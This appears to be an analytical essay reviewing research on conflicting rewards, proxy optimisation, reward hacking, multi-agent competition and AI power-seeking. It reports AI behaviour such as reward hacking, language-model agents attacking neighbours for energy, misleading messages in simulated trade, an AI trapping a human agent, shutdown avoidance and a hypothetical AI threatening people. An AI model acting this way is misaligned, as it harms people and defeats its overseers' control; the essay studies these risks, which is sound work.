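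With a larger pool, conflict begins later. If there are 15 units, 11 can go to R2 before R1's reward falls. Using some of the pool to enlarge it can also help. If 1 unit is used to make a tool that yields 3 more, the pool grows from 10 to 12, and 8 units can go to R2 without reducing R1's reward. Acquisition is positive-sum here because the new units aren't taken from anything that affects either reward. If the optimiser cleared a wood to enlarge a field, and R1 depended on the number of trees, the clearing itself would reduce R1's reward.

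### The shadow price

In the example the point of conflict is easy to see because R1 needs exactly 4 units. The general test is the shadow price, an economist's term for what one more unit of a limited resource would be worth. Let W(B) be the highest weighted mix that an optimiser can reach with a pool of B units. The shadow price is

$$\mu = \frac{dW}{dB}$$

It is zero while some of the pool is left over (the limit is slack) and positive once the limit binds. Suppose R2 can use only 8 units and both rewards have a weight of 1. Together, the two rewards can use 12 units.

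| Pool | Best total | Unused | Worth of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 0 |

If the rewards don't interact and their returns never increase, the best division of the pool satisfies a simple condition. Let w_i be the weight of reward i and V_i′(x_i) what one more unit would add to it. Then

$$w_i V_i'(x_i) \le \mu, \quad \text{with equality if } x_i > 0$$

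If a reward is allocated some of the resource, the last unit increases it by the shadow price, and if it is allocated none, a first unit would increase it by no more than the shadow price.

Most things people value have no sharp cut-off like R1's. With the square-root returns used earlier and equal weights of 1, the shadow price is 0.22 for a pool of 10 and 0.11 for a pool of 40. It keeps falling as the pool grows but never reaches zero, so no pool is large enough to remove the conflict entirely. The size of the price is therefore more informative here than its sign, though the size also depends on the scale of the rewards.

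The shadow price also helps to distinguish shortage from antagonism. In the earlier strong example with k = 2, each unit spent on one reward lowered the other by 2 points, so an optimiser near even odds spent nothing. All 10 units were left over, so the shadow price was zero, yet neither reward could rise without the other falling. A conflict that persists at a shadow price of zero must have a cause other than shortage, which supports Armstrong's view that antagonism is the harder problem. However, a positive price doesn't rule out antagonism. At k = 1 and 50.1% confidence in R1, the optimiser spent the whole budget because each unit added 0.002 to the mix, even though it also lowered the other reward by 1 point.

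### An objective that leaves something out

So far, the optimiser's objective has included both rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that if the objective leaves something out, a shortage can do unlimited damage without any antagonism.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers called attributes, each measuring something that a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so raising one attribute far enough means lowering another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, b_i.

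The person can change the world only through a robot. They give it a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, because engineering and human thought have limits and listing every attribute would be intractable. The robot moves the world smoothly from its starting state through other possible states. In the long run it brings the proxy to its highest possible value, or raises it without limit if it has none. The person knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

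By Theorem 1, if the world settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly to relax the constraint, then raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not even be bad. For example, suppose U is the sum of two attributes and cannot exceed 10. A robot that counts only the first attribute can move the world from (5, 5) to (10, 0), or to (1,010, −1,000) if the second attribute can go that low, and U is still 10.

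Theorem 2 identifies when omitting an attribute from the proxy can cause unlimited loss of utility. For a given level of utility u, a state is good enough if it is possible and worth at least u. The theorem requires the good-enough states to form a compact set for every u. For lists of numbers, this means that the set includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. When this holds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility to u or below, provided the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. Since u can be any number, the possible loss has no limit.

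The proof extends the previous one. Because the set of good-enough states is compact, at least one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. Slightly lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees some of the resource to spend on an attribute that the proxy includes. If the floor permits this, the new state has a higher proxy value than any good-enough state. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its limit must therefore eventually exceed the highest value among good-enough states, and from then on the world is worth less than u.

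The converse of the theorem also holds. If the good-enough states extend to infinity for some u, the robot can raise some proxy as far as possible while utility keeps returning to u or more. In the example with the simple sum, the states with a total of 10 form an endless line, which is why neglect did not lower utility.

### The same curve can protect or harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the damage to trade-offs that are worthwhile at first and become counterproductive. Their measure of this is the sensitivity of an attribute:

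$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource. The numerator is the utility added by a small increase in the attribute, and the denominator is the amount of the resource that increase uses. Sensitivity falls as the attribute grows if each further increase adds less utility, uses more of the resource, or both.

Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together are sufficient for Theorem 2 to apply. First, each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero. Second, U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Third, an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resource.

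The saturating score from the previous section, 1 − exp(−V/5), meets these conditions if the attributes must still sum to at most 10.

| State | Total as a simple sum | Total with the saturating score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 1.26 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.86 |
| (20, −10) | 10 | −5.41 |
| (30, −20) | 10 | −52.6 |

An optimiser that maximised the last column would stop at (5, 5), because taking anything more from the second attribute would lose more value than it gained. Here diminishing returns protect the second attribute. A robot whose proxy counts only the first attribute would continue down the table, because the proxy gives the second no value at any level. In both cases, each further unit taken from the second attribute is more valuable than the last, but this restrains only an optimiser whose objective includes that value. Armstrong's condition that the learning process should explicitly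 include diminishing returns is therefore not enough if the process omits an attribute.

The bottom rows also depend on a negative amount of one attribute freeing resources for the other. This can happen when the world already contains something that the optimiser can use up, but not when neglecting an attribute means using no resources on it, as with jars of honey. Suppose R2 counts standing trees and R1 counts planks. The trees stand without any effort, so every plank pushes R2 below the default of no effort. By the earlier definition this is a strong negative interaction, though it comes entirely from a shortage of wood. Armstrong's contrast between scarce resources and antagonistic preferences is therefore less sharp than it looks, because one reward may count the resource that another uses.

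### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that ranks posts or videos. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high.

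Suppose the starting values are (1, 1, 7, 7), whose squares add up to exactly 100. As the system raises revenue and engagement equally, it has to lower the other two.

| Revenue, engagement (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility | Sensitivity of each counted attribute | Sensitivity of each ignored attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
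| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.07 | No limit |

Total utility rises from 16 to 20 and then drops to 14.1. The last stretch is wasteful because it adds only 0.14 points of proxy and removes 2 points of diversity and well-being. A system that stopped 1% short of the highest possible proxy would leave the designers as well off as they were at the start.

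The limit binds from the beginning, so diversity and well-being start to fall at the first step. The changes still benefit the designers as a whole until all four attributes reach 5. Conflict between attributes begins when the limit binds, but the total starts to fall when the attributes being raised become less sensitive than those being lowered. At the turning point, every sensitivity is 0.1, which is also the shadow price for someone who counts all four attributes.

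With a limit of 400 instead of 100 and the same start, diversity and well-being use 98 units, which leaves 302 for revenue and engagement. If the system leaves diversity and well-being unchanged for as long as it can, revenue and engagement reach about 12.3 each, and total utility rises to 38.6. The limit then binds, and utility immediately starts to fall, ending at 28.3, because diversity and well-being are by then the more sensitive pair. The higher limit delays the conflict and gives a better final state, but utility drops 10.3 points from its peak instead of 5.9.

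The outcome in the example is much milder than in Theorem 2. A squared constraint treats −3 like +3, so pushing diversity below zero frees no resources and the fall stops at zero. The example's good-enough states form a compact set, as the theorem requires, but the example breaks the model's assumption that C always rises with each attribute, because the square of a negative number falls as the number rises towards zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nonetheless describe the example as meeting the theorem's conditions. In their simulation, utility eventually ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains. This result also depends on the starting point. From (1, 1, 1, 9.85), a proxy that adds up any two attributes raises the total from 12.85 to 14.1.

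### Partial neglect

The robot in this model gives an omitted attribute no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, instead consider an AI agent that has partly adopted its designers' goals. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to easier ones.

The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy and formatting. More effort on a quality always improves it, with diminishing returns, so the budget always binds and its shadow price is always positive. The evaluation covers only some of the qualities. If w_i is the true importance of a quality, r_i its weight in the evaluation and θ the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, the agent acts as though the quality had the weight

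$$\theta r_i + (1-\theta)w_i \ \text{ if measured}, \qquad (1-\theta)w_i \ \text{ if unmeasured}$$

Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than its ideal share, and gets strictly less if every quality receives some effort under both the actual and the ideal division. Their proof relies on unmeasured qualities having the lowest ratio of acting weight to true weight. If one of them received more than its ideal share, the shadow price would have to be so low that every other quality also received more, and total effort would exceed the budget.

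For example, suppose two equally important qualities have square-root returns, the budget is 10, and the evaluation gives the measured quality its correct weight of 1.

| θ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |

In this model, the neglect always occurs when θ is above zero, but an agent halfway to caring only about its evaluation loses just 5% of the value. The loss can't exceed 29% here, because quality can't fall below zero.

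Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If all the tools interact, there are 55 things to check with 10 tools (10 tools and 45 pairs) and 5,050 with 100 tools. If evaluators manage five checks per tool, their coverage falls from 91% to 10%. This fall follows from the assumptions, but the claim that the problem grows without limit needs more support. The theorem compares one evaluation with the ideal and doesn't show that the loss rises as coverage falls. The loss also depends on how important the unchecked interactions are.

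### Every attribute counted, at the wrong rate

Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model insightful but too narrow in its choice of proxies. A proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. In response, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute people care about but may trade one for another at the wrong rate. For instance, people might value 2a + b while the agent maximises a + 2b.

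The theorem assumes that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. For any level of human value η, there is a tradeoff proxy that brings expected human value to η or below, whatever optimisation method the agent uses, if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to people. This is because, for any point on the frontier, one can construct a proxy that increases with every attribute and has its only maximum at that point. The worst outcome that optimising a tradeoff proxy can lead to is therefore the point on the frontier that people value least.

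Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that buys ingredients from a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. At one end of its frontier, it serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody, and some proxy that rewards both meals and satisfaction would still lead it there.

In the recommender example, the worst point on the frontier is (10, 0, 0, 0), where only ad revenue is left and the total is 10. That is lower than the 14.1 the system reached by ignoring two attributes. But the proxy's weights have to be very wrong to bring the system close to that point. If the proxy weights revenue twice as heavily as each of the other attributes, the total is 18.9 out of a possible 20. Weighting it ten times as heavily gives 12.8, and a hundred times as heavily gives 10.3. Moderate errors do little harm because this frontier is rounded, unlike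 the left/right robot's.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability for each possible proxy. Giving simpler functions higher probability would be a natural choice, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and changing the language can make any given proxy's probability arbitrarily large or small. They also note that a tradeoff proxy at least leads to the frontier. It could bring about the worst possible state only if that state were on the frontier, which they consider possible but not very natural. The recommender's worst state, with all four attributes at zero, is not on the frontier.

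*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross's informal account of the work, mentions that each attribute could also be one person's entire value function. An agent that favours everyone's good could then still settle on a point where one person gets nearly everything and the others next to nothing.

### Stopping early, holding still and updating

In the recommender example, the designers would have done best to stop the system halfway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a general result of this kind, Goldilocks' Law. Unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy brings about a catastrophe. Yet however little information they supply, there is a proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the present level of true reward. This fits the five environments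 of Laidlaw and colleagues, where a penalty for departing from normal behaviour turned harmful proxies into useful ones. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best one. With all such limits, it is hard to know how much optimisation is too much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other remedies and a combination of them. They assume throughout that utility has constant or diminishing returns and that costs don't fall as attributes grow.

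One remedy is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The proxy is then the person's own utility function with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The robot may use slack resources and redistribute what the mentioned attributes already have, but it can't take resources from the others. In the larger recommender example, with a limit of 400, it would raise total utility to the peak of 38.6 and stop. In the original example, it couldn't improve on the starting utility of 16, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units and the best split of the other 2 between revenue and engagement is the current 1 each. The remedy also assumes that the robot can avoid affecting many things that nobody has told it about. Penalties on side effects, like those of Krakovna and colleagues, are early attempts at this,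 and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult.

The other remedy is to let the person intervene at regular intervals, either to give the robot a new proxy or to switch it off. This guarantees nothing on its own, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone could react. In the worst case, the best choice is therefore to switch it off immediately. To address this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers the attributes missing from the proxy only as far as it needs to to raise the ones included.

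With an efficient robot, the person should put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy. Near the current state, every unit of resource then moves from something the person cares about less to something they care about more, so utility rises. The robot must be slow enough to stay in the region where this holds between updates. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the person would choose revenue and engagement, let the robot work until all four attributes reached 5, where their total is highest, and then switch it off.

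The guarantee can lapse before the total reaches its maximum. Suppose the proxy can hold two attributes and the state is (3, 3, 3, 8.54), with a total of 17.5, which is 2.5 below the maximum. The first three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. Whichever two of them the person chooses, the robot might take resources from the one left out instead of from the fourth attribute, which has plenty.

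Combining the remedies solves this. At each update, the person includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the others fixed. The robot can then only move resources from where they matter least to where they matter most.

| Step | State | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3, 3, 8.54) | 17.5 |
| Balance the first and fourth | (6.40, 3, 3, 6.40) | 18.8 |
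| Balance the first and second | (5, 5, 3, 6.40) | 19.4 |
| Balance the third and fourth | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state in general. The proof relies on the assumptions behind both remedies, including that the robot doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

Updating the proxy also requires knowledge that the designers may lack. In the model, the person sees the whole state at every update and knows how sensitive each attribute is, including those left out of the proxy. This is reasonable if attributes were left out only because the robot can handle a limited number at once. But in the recommender example, the designers left out well-being because it was hard to measure. They would see the proxy rise steadily from 2 to 14.1, with no sign that total utility had peaked when the proxy stood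 at 10.

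## Checking for competition between separate agents

A single optimiser only divides its budget, but when each reward function has its own agent, the agents may also use resources to compete for a larger share. Neither Armstrong nor the commenter worked out how much is lost to this competition.

### A contest over 10 units

Economists often study this cost with a model named after Gordon Tullock. Suppose two agents want the same pool of 10 units. They spend e1 and e2 from their own resources, and each receives a share of the pool equal to its share of the total spending. The first agent ends up with

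$$10\,\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_2} - e_1$$

Agent 1 gains 10e2/(e1 + e2)² units for each extra unit it spends, so it should keep spending until that figure falls to 1. If both agents do this, each spends 2.5 and receives 5, for a net gain of 2.5. With a peaceful split, each would have had 5.

Neither agent can stop the competition by holding back on its own. If one spends nothing, the other can take the whole pool by spending almost nothing. If one spends only 1, the other does best by spending about 2.2, which leaves it with 4.7 and the first agent with 2.2.

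Each agent gains 2.5 compared with leaving the pool unused, but loses 2.5 compared with splitting it peacefully. A single optimiser could choose the peaceful split, so the split is the better default for measuring the effect of having separate agents.

The loss also depends on how much an agent gains from extra effort, how many agents compete and how each agent values the others' outcomes. In the table, an agent's net units are what it receives from the pool minus what it spends.

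| Version of the contest | Each agent spends | Each agent's net units |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shares follow the square root of spending | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Shares follow the square of spending | 5 | 0 |
| Each agent values the other's units at a fifth of its own | 2 | 3 |
| Each agent counts the other's units as an equal loss | 5 | 0 |
| Ten agents instead of two | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The fifth row is the antagonistic case, which destroys twice as much value as the basic contest. This partly supports Armstrong's view, since antagonism does more damage than scarcity here. But scarcity alone still destroys half the pool's value when two agents are indifferent to each other, and nine-tenths when there are ten such agents.

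Agents have a reason to compete for a resource only when its limit binds. If each agent can use only 4 units, an even split of the pool gives both more than they need. Each can cut its spending and still have enough, so spending falls to zero. If each can use 6 units, the pool is only 2 units short of what they want in total, yet both again spend 2.5, wasting 5 units between them. The shadow price can therefore show that a contest is possible, but not how much the agents will waste on it.

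### Measuring what a position is worth

In the contest, both agents want the same units. Agents with unrelated goals might still compete, because money, energy and room to move are useful for almost any goal. AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) explored it in small grid worlds with two agents, one representing a human (H) and the other a powerful AI (A).

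They measured how useful a state is with a quantity called POWER, which Turner and colleagues had defined for single agents in 2021. For H in state s, it is

$$\text{POWER}_H(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_H(s) - R_H(s)\big]$$

V_H(s) is the total discounted reward that H collects from s onwards. The closer the discount factor γ is to 1, the more far-sighted the agent is. The average is taken over many possible pairs of reward functions for H and A. Subtracting R_H(s) removes the reward for the current state, which H gets whatever it does next, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single turn's reward. In these experiments, each state's reward was a random number between 0 and 1, so an agent with no influence over events would have a POWER of 0.5, and one that could always collect the maximum reward would have a POWER of 1.

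For each pair of reward functions, the procedure has three steps.

1. H learns the best policy for its own reward while A moves at random. This represents people living in a world without powerful AI.
2. H's policy is then frozen, and A learns the best policy for its own reward against it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still.
3. The experimenters work out how much each agent earns from every state when both follow these policies.

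Averaging over the pairs gives each agent's POWER in every state. The correlation between the two agents' POWER values shows whether states that are useful to one agent tend to be useful to the other. It ranges from 1, where the values rise and fall together, to −1, where one rises exactly as the other falls.

The smallest world was a 3×3 grid where the agents could pass through each other. It had 81 states, one for each combination of their positions. When both agents had the same reward function, their POWER was equal in every state. H had slightly more POWER in a corner with A in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with A in a corner (0.914), because A was the better optimiser and worked for the same goal.

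When the reward functions were unrelated, the correlation between the agents' POWER fell to about −0.5. H did best when it was in the centre and A was in a corner, where A had the fewest options. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

They also tested partly shared goals, giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and unrelated rewards otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. That threshold depends on how the goals are mixed. The Tullock contest has no threshold, since any concern for the other agent reduces spending, but valuing the other's units at a fifth of one's own removes only a fifth of the waste.

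### Unrelated goals about the same state

The −0.5 is striking because the agents on the small grid couldn't block, push or rob each other. Harris and Suo explain in a footnote that the agents still affected each other because each reward function scores combinations of positions. When A moves, H has a completely different set of rewards for the squares it could go to.

The agents are like two people with unrelated tastes who share a thermostat. Neither wants to thwart the other, but both care about the same setting. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's, so the correlation across all 81 combinations would be exactly zero. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete when those goals concern something they control jointly, which is narrower than the phrase "by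 default" suggests.

### Blocking a corridor

Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open squares and kept their goals unrelated. In one version the agents could again share a square, and in the other they could not, which meant one agent could block the other.

| Agents | Correlation when they can share a square | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
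| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban on sharing squares made short-sighted agents compete less. When the agents could pass through each other, H had more POWER with A in a corridor right beside it (0.680) than with A at a junction farther away (0.653), where A had more options. Under the ban, an adjacent A blocked one of H's moves, so H had less POWER with A beside it (0.640) than with A at the junction (0.651). A also lost options when the two were close. Both agents therefore did better with some distance between them, which made the correlation less negative.

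For far-sighted agents, the ban had the opposite effect. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and A could trap H there by standing at the exit. A's POWER was highest when H was inside and A was two steps from being able to close it off, while H's POWER was low in those states. As Harris and Suo raised γ, this option appeared quite abruptly somewhere above 0.9, which surprised them. Blocking takes A time now and brings a benefit only later, so a short-sighted agent gets little from it.

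These results cover only two values of γ in one maze. Foresight alone did not increase competition, since far-sighted agents that could share squares had the least negative of the four correlations. The increase came from combining foresight with a way to confine the other agent.

Harris and Suo acknowledge that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, a handful chosen from hundreds of experiments, and they have not studied systematically how often the pattern occurs. Their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas they expect real rewards to be sparser. They also build the AI's dominance into the procedure, because H learns its policy before A starts optimising and never revises it, even when A exploits it. Two agents that kept adapting to each other might compete more, or they might learn to take turns.

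The correlation is a crude measure, as they acknowledge. Suppose A scores 100 outcomes evenly from 0 to 1, and H gives the same scores to all but A's favorite, which H scores 0. The correlation between their rewards is about 0.94, yet if A gets its way, it brings about an outcome that H scores 0. Two friends who build things together in the video game *Minecraft* may also have positively correlated POWER overall and still compete for a particular block of gold, since only one of them can mine it.

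The correlation also does not account for H's baseline, which is the POWER it had before A began to optimise. If A's presence raised H's POWER by 0.2 in every state, H would be better off everywhere, but the correlation would not change. A negative correlation therefore shows that the agents prefer different states, but not that either is worse off because of the other. Testing for that would require comparing H's POWER with its baseline.

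### Scarce and plentiful resources

A more direct check is to vary the amount of a resource and watch what the agents do. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2017 with a game called Gathering, in which two learning agents collected apples. Each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. They started with no knowledge of the game, so the behaviour came from the rewards and the environment.

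More recent experiments use language models, whose behaviour is shaped by their training text. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two copies of a model side by side on a grid without food and gave each 20 units of energy. Moving used 2 units, staying put used 1, and an agent that ran out died. Each agent could share energy with its neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game.

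| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |

The other four models never attacked in either version. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models have absorbed survival instincts from human writing and that larger models are more aggressive. The second claim fits their results poorly, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one.

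The paper interprets that fall as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine instinct rather than strategic play. It could equally mean that the model attacks when it takes the prompt for a certain kind of story. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, because it had no matching trial with the same two agents and plenty of food. In a separate simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o often shared but still attacked occasionally.

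*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) gives another reason to make that comparison. In its simulation, agents could share resources fairly, transfer them to one another or exploit a source in a way that harmed humans. When resources were abundant, some models committed almost no transgressions, while others committed up to 36 per simulation. If a model transgresses often when resources are abundant, scarcity can't explain all of its transgressions when they are scarce.

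*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) allows a closer comparison because its evidence comes from within a single market. It compares the messages that trading agents sent when their inventory was in the lowest quarter for that run with those they sent at other times. The odds that a message was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when stock was low (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If 20 in 100 messages were misaligned at other times, about 28 in 100 would be misaligned when stock was low.

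The size of the effect depends on which language model labels the messages. With two replacement judges, the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and with a core set of labels from three judges it fell to 1.10. All three intervals include 1, the value for no effect. The cause is also unclear. Agents might be competing by misstating facts to obtain stock, as we would expect from the contest model, or they might skip checks when they are under pressure, which would not be competition.

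Scarcity can also cause losses without any hostility. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The models didn't know its capacity or how many others there were. When the resource was scarce, using a mixture of models and letting each learn from its own rewards made overload more likely. Overload was less likely when the models formed groups, which Johnson calls tribes.

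Some overload is hard to avoid in this setting. Suppose seven agents share a capacity of one, and each independently tries one turn in seven, for an average of one attempt per turn. Two or more will try at once on about 26% of turns. A single optimiser could prevent this by giving each agent its own turn, so the overload is another disadvantage of separate control. It would remain even if every agent valued the others' rewards.

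Agents can also respond to scarcity by building institutions. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid world where language-model agents live for at most 100 steps, gather food and leave written notes that outlast them. In one run with scarce food, notes about first meetings developed into a formal protocol for sharing energy, and later into a plan that drew on other agents' maps of the food. In another series of notes, agents ordered everyone to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for freedom. Only the sharing protocol and the later plan reduce what agents lose by competing.

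A comparison of scarcity and abundance can easily go wrong if the conditions differ in other ways. In the same project, agents in the main scarce condition remembered one step, while agents in the abundant condition remembered 20, so any difference between the two might come from memory instead of food. A separate scarce condition with 20 steps of memory makes a fairer comparison, although food was still spread evenly in the abundant world and concentrated in patches in the scarce one.

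Few of these simulations can measure the waste in the contest model, because agents can usually think and argue without using up resources. In *The Energy Society* (2026), generating text uses up the same budget that keeps an agent running. Researchers could use a design like this to compare how much agents use up in dealing with one another and how much they would keep under an agreed split.

### Agents that cannot reach each other

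Turner describes an extreme case in which competition disappears. A line divides the universe into two halves, with people in one and an AI in the other. People specify the AI's utility function at the start, and after that neither half can affect the other. Both sides care about both halves, and the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the halves.

The people's half then adds the same amount to the AI's expected utility whatever the AI does, so it has no reason to take anything from them or seek power over them, even if its goals are terrible. Its own half may still turn out badly. For instance, the people may have given it a flawed proxy, which it will pursue without restraint, so the Goodhart effect remains even without competition.

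Turner assumes that the AI considers only what its actions cause. An AI with a different decision theory might commit to making its half as bad as possible for people unless they run their half to suit it. Since people care about both halves, this threat might work without any contact between them and the AI, if they could predict it.

In practice, people and AI systems share one world, and Turner agrees that the common worry about power-seeking is usually right. The scenario is still useful because it shows the need to check whether one agent's effort can change what the other gets. In the Tullock contest, a wall between the agents corresponds to fixed shares. If each receives 5 units whatever it spends, neither spends anything. Locks, property law and limits on computer access are partial walls. They reduce the return on effort, as in the square-root version of the contest, but take resources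 to maintain.

### How far power-seeking is predictable

When agents are neither completely separate nor in open contest, it would help to know which of them will try to gain power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict about an agent when we know nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is random, meaning no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it prefers.

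Tarsney defines power by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to this second case, since they help with nearly any goal, but he warns that treating them this way involves quite a bit of idealisation.

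Most real choices open some options and close others, and the prediction can fail for these choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. His proof compares two kinds of power over, say, ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

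| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of tripling one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't say which position an agent will prefer without knowing whether it is easy or hard to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

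This weakens the case for expecting competition everywhere, but Tarsney himself gives the best reply. For every agent of this kind, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The incompleteness therefore matters much less for an AI with a good chance of dominating everyone else. It matters more in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking power is risky.

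More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different things and stop deferring to one another, each can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power for oneself requires taking it from others. Harris and Suo's dead-end corridor is one small case where it does.

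### From useful power to pursued power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe depends on the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This is much stronger than the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals, or that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

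In the contest model, an agent that values another agent's units as highly as its own spends nothing on the contest, however useful the units are to it. So we can't predict how hard an agent will fight from the usefulness of the units alone. But mild concern for the other agent may not be enough to prevent waste, since agents that value each other's units a fifth as much as their own still waste 4 of the 10 units.

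Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have more POWER under most ways of assigning rewards to states, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Thorstad raises three objections to these theorems.

His first objection is that the theorems mainly support the claim that agents will avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents will gather resources to the detriment of others. The maze is slight evidence for the conjecture, since far-sighted A gained from being able to trap H. But it is only one maze, and trapping someone in a corridor is very different from disempowering humanity.

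In Thorstad's second objection, designers offer the agent Dreamland instead of a single shutdown state. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If the network has enough states, the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal. Thorstad argues that either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sophisticated agent will see that the states are all much alike, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

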